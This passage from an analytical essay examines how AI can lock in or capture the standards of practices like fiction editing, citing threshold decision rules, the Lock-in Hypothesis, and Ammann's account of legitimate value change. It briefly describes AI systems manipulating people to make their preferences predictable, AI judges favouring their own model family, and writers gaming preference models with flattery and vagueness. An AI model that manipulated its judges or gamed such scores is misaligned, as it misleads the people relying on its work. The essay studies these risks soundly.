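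The table leaves out the effort of running and reviewing the trial. If that effort subtracts 0.15 from the trial's value, a trial is the best choice only when confidence is between 57.5 and 95 percent. Below that range the magazine should keep its old standard, and above it the magazine should adopt the new one without a trial. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same structure in medicine, where doctors withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat at once when it is above a higher one, and order a test only in between.

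People will disagree about how to weigh the harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment, and editors vary in the same way. An editor who thinks losing the ragged ending would be twice as bad would set *A* at 8 and want 89 percent confidence. Another, whose taste has already changed, may see no loss and set *A* near zero. Editors would therefore be wise to agree on how to weigh the harms before comparing the stories. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the weight given to harm. An editor who lowers *p* because she suspects capture should not raise *A* for the same reason.

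### What makes it hard to go back

A trial limits the harm from a mistake only if the practice can still reverse it. If 4 percent of a practice's judges retire each year and all their replacements learn from the new canon, 82 percent of the old judges will remain after five years but only 44 percent after twenty. Even those who remain will have spent those years reading new work. Skills disappear too. A writer who has never had to make a ragged ending work can't teach others how, and a magazine that wanted such endings again would have few good ones to choose from.

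AI systems trained during the trial also learn from the new canon. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how this can compound in science. Training on people's preferences pulls a model towards what its raters already believe, the model's output enters the literature, and later models train on that literature. Models trained on AI text also tend to lose rarer kinds of writing with each generation.

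A magazine that trains an AI on its past decisions has a related problem, because such a system inherits the biases of the people who made those decisions (*Innovating with Generative AI*, 2026). The paper recommends training on later outcomes instead, but a rejected idea usually has none because nobody built it. Likewise, nobody knows how readers would have liked the ragged endings that the magazine turned down.

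### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models can trap each other in this way. They use *lock-in* for a state in which one set of ideas becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from everyone's current opinion, giving each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and tells everyone its conclusion, to which each person gives a weight λ₂. The mistake is that people treat the AI's conclusion as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of those old opinions by

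(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the recycled opinions fade and everyone eventually settles on the true value. If it is above 1, the recycled opinions grow faster than new measurements arrive, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the true value. With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

They also simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and announced the result. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and given them no new evidence that could have corrected it.

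For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over about a year. They arranged the concepts in people's messages into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downward on the days when the site switched to a newer version, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

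Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. The evidence also falls short of showing lock-in. People's questions to a chatbot are a poor record of what they believe, and a discovery can also reduce diversity, as when Go players gave up losing openings. The mathematical result assumes that people keep trusting the AI as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

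Other experiments suggest that lock-in is avoidable. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes research in which AI-only groups started out more diverse but became less so over successive rounds, while mixed groups of people and AI stayed diverse the longest. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites the same pattern in networks that revised stories, but notes that contact with AI can amplify people's small initial biases. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) observes that nobody has yet studied the full feedback loop, in which AI makes people's work more alike and that work then trains the next AI.

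### Measures that keep a change reversible

In the formula for lock-in, if both weights are 0.2 and all 100 people consult the AI, the product is 4. If 80 of them stop consulting it, only the other 20 pass its opinions back to it, and the product falls to 0.8. Few practices could persuade four-fifths of their members to avoid AI. A separate panel of five would do almost nothing to stop the loop, but it could still reveal that the others' opinions had changed.

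Such a panel is expensive because its members have to give up useful tools and avoid much of what their colleagues are reading. They may also miss real improvements and so become worse judges. A reference set is much cheaper. The word-frequency database wordfreq, for example, covers language only up to 2021, and in 2024 its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because AI-generated text had polluted its sources. A frozen collection gradually becomes less relevant, so a practice also needs people who can still explain why the works in it were good.

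Another option is to keep parts of a practice free of AI. Go organisers forbid players to consult a program during tournament games. The ban preserves the skill of choosing moves unaided but not the old taste in moves, since the same players train with programs at home. *when does ai threaten the meaning of human activities* uses MacIntyre's idea of a practice to pick out activities that may deserve protection from AI that replaces people. The harm from excluding AI depends on who else relies on the work. Patients could be harmed if a hospital ward excluded it, while readers would lose very little if a poetry prize did.

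Competition between AI producers helps only if their systems differ. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates the extreme case, in which the AI tells every scientist who asks for advice to copy whoever is currently doing best. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who rely on the same model make correlated errors, and that ChatGPT can improve individual stories while making them more alike as a group. Three magazines that each use a different company's model have some protection against this, though less if the companies trained on the same books. The magazines also give up the convenience of a shared system, and one of them will probably be using the worst of the three models.

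The producer of the work should not control the judging either, and barring it from grading its own work is not enough. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), AI judges from four model families compared answers, and no judge saw its own. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5 percent of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Independent judging is slow and expensive, especially when people do it. Ansari and colleagues cite a review showing that AI models increasingly judge medical AI, and that these judges most often come from OpenAI, which also makes some of the systems they judge.

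The decision rule most directly supports staged adoption. A magazine might judge a fifth of its stories by the new standard for five years and then decide whether to extend it. Without a review date, the trial will become permanent. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. That trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The magazine should therefore decide in advance what result will end its own trial and who has the authority to end it.

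Frequent reviews carry a risk of their own. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a system that adopts any change with a higher measured score. If the typical change is slightly harmful and the measurements are noisy, some harmful changes will look like gains. True quality then falls a little with each adoption, even though the measured score rose each time. A practice can reduce this risk by requiring a clear margin of improvement and judging fresh works at each review, but it will then reject some small improvements.

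### When caution is the mistake

Established judges have often been wrong about new work. In 1867 the jury of the Paris Salon, the official exhibition that could make a French painter's career, turned down Monet's *Women in the Garden*. Monet, Renoir, Degas and others organised their own exhibition in 1874, and the kind of painting the jury refused now draws crowds. In mathematics, Heegner died before his colleagues accepted his proof. When rejection lasts that long, *R* is no longer 1. If the rejection also lasts twenty years, both costs are 4 and the threshold for permanent adoption drops from 80 percent to 50.

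The Salon is a less damaging example than it seems, because people remember the great painters whom juries refused and forget the thousands of ordinary painters they also refused. The famous cases show that juries made terrible mistakes, but not how often a rejected painting was good. Cutting's experiments also suggest that people later admired the Impressionists partly because they saw their pictures so often.

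Still, caution is also a bias, because evaluators tend to give too much weight to what could go wrong with a new idea. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests having an AI write the strongest case for the idea before they score it. The Impressionists had a better remedy, which was to show their work elsewhere. A practice can tolerate a few strict juries if it has several independent magazines, prizes or galleries, but not if it has only one jury.

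Protecting an old canon is also a use of power. The people who want to keep it often have jobs, reputations and expensive training that depend on it. Protecting it can harm outsiders, such as scientists who use AI to write in a second language. If an AI-free panel's verdict always prevailed, the panel would control the practice's standards the way an official academy does. The panel should be able to delay a change and demand reasons for it, but not veto it forever.

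### Who should decide

Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people can judge how a change of values came about even when they can't agree on whether the new values are better. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she holds that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the people undergoing it direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

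Three of Ammann's examples end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate, but finds Finley's unclear.

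Editors who came to like smooth endings by reading thousands of them are in Finley's position. Nobody forced them, but they didn't set out to change their taste either. Reference sets, trials and review dates reduce the harm from an error. On Ammann's account, they also make the change itself more legitimate, because they give the editors a way to notice it and turn back.

Ammann is especially concerned about systems that predict what people want and can improve their predictions by making people more predictable. In a reply to *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a reader objects that most recommendation systems don't plan far enough ahead to do this, so much of their influence is a side effect. The reader worries more about AI trained to achieve long-term results because, even if its makers mean well, it has the same incentive as the AI that made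 Bob a conspiracy theorist. Both kinds of influence can capture a standard. A side effect may stop when the producer learns of it, but a system with an incentive to change its judges may find another way to change them.

Legitimacy does not settle who should have the final say. MacIntyre's account favours practitioners, since only they can recognise the internal goods. But translators have a financial motive to find AI prose lifeless if they are losing work to it, or to admire it if they earn a living polishing AI drafts. Others would let the people affected decide, such as patients and readers, though these people may not notice what they are losing. Some would prefer that nobody decide for everyone, so that each magazine could print what it liked. That works well for fiction as long as readers have a real choice of magazines, but a hospital has to settle on a definition of disease.

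The decision rule suggests a way to divide the work. Patients can judge better than doctors how bad a needless operation would be compared with a missed cancer, so they should have a large say in setting *A* and *R*. People who can judge the evidence should estimate *p*. This division helps less with poetry, where the people who judge the work are often the same people a bad standard would harm. The company that makes the AI should not set *A* and *R* or estimate *p* in either case.

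### What to ask of the AI

Grietzer's filter relies on a practice's members to select which of the AI's contributions deserve to spread, which he compares in The Gradient to natural selection. But the filter protects the practice only while that selection is independent of the AI. An AI mathematician that also referees papers, recommends what students should read and helps to train the next AI referee influences mathematics through those roles as well as through its theorems.

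Grietzer calls activities such as coaching and public education *support practices*, and says each needs its own ethics. For an AI whose work competes for admiration, those ethics should be strict. Neither it nor other models in its family should grade its output or its rivals'. If it teaches, it should be able to teach the older methods well and make the best case for them.

It should also avoid tuning its work to whatever wins the judges' approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined preference models, AI judges that developers train to predict what people will like. Features such as flattery, padding and vagueness correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. A writing system trained to score well with such a model would learn to add features that people slightly dislike.

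Human judges are a harder case, because good novelists also try to move readers. One test is whether judges would stand by their reaction after learning what caused it. An editor who learns that a story moved her because its last scene changed the meaning of the first will probably admire it more. If she learns instead that she gives higher marks to stories that flatter her profession, she will want to reread the story. An AI should be willing to tell judges about any such pattern it finds in their marks, and should stop using the ones they would want to correct for.

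*Innovating with Generative AI* cites a field experiment in which AI recommendations given without reasons improved evaluators' decisions. When the AI added written justifications, evaluators followed its recommendations more often but decided no better than they did without AI. Judges should therefore record a verdict on the work before they read the AI's case for it, even if that case is honest, and then note whether it changed their minds.

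An AI could follow all these rules and still capture a practice by producing too much admired work. Holding back isn't an easy solution, because people may need the proof or treatment it withholds, and choosing what to withhold would also shape the practice. The limits on volume have to come from the practice, as arXiv's cap did. The AI can help by labelling everything it makes, so that people know which stories to leave out when they compile the next reference set.
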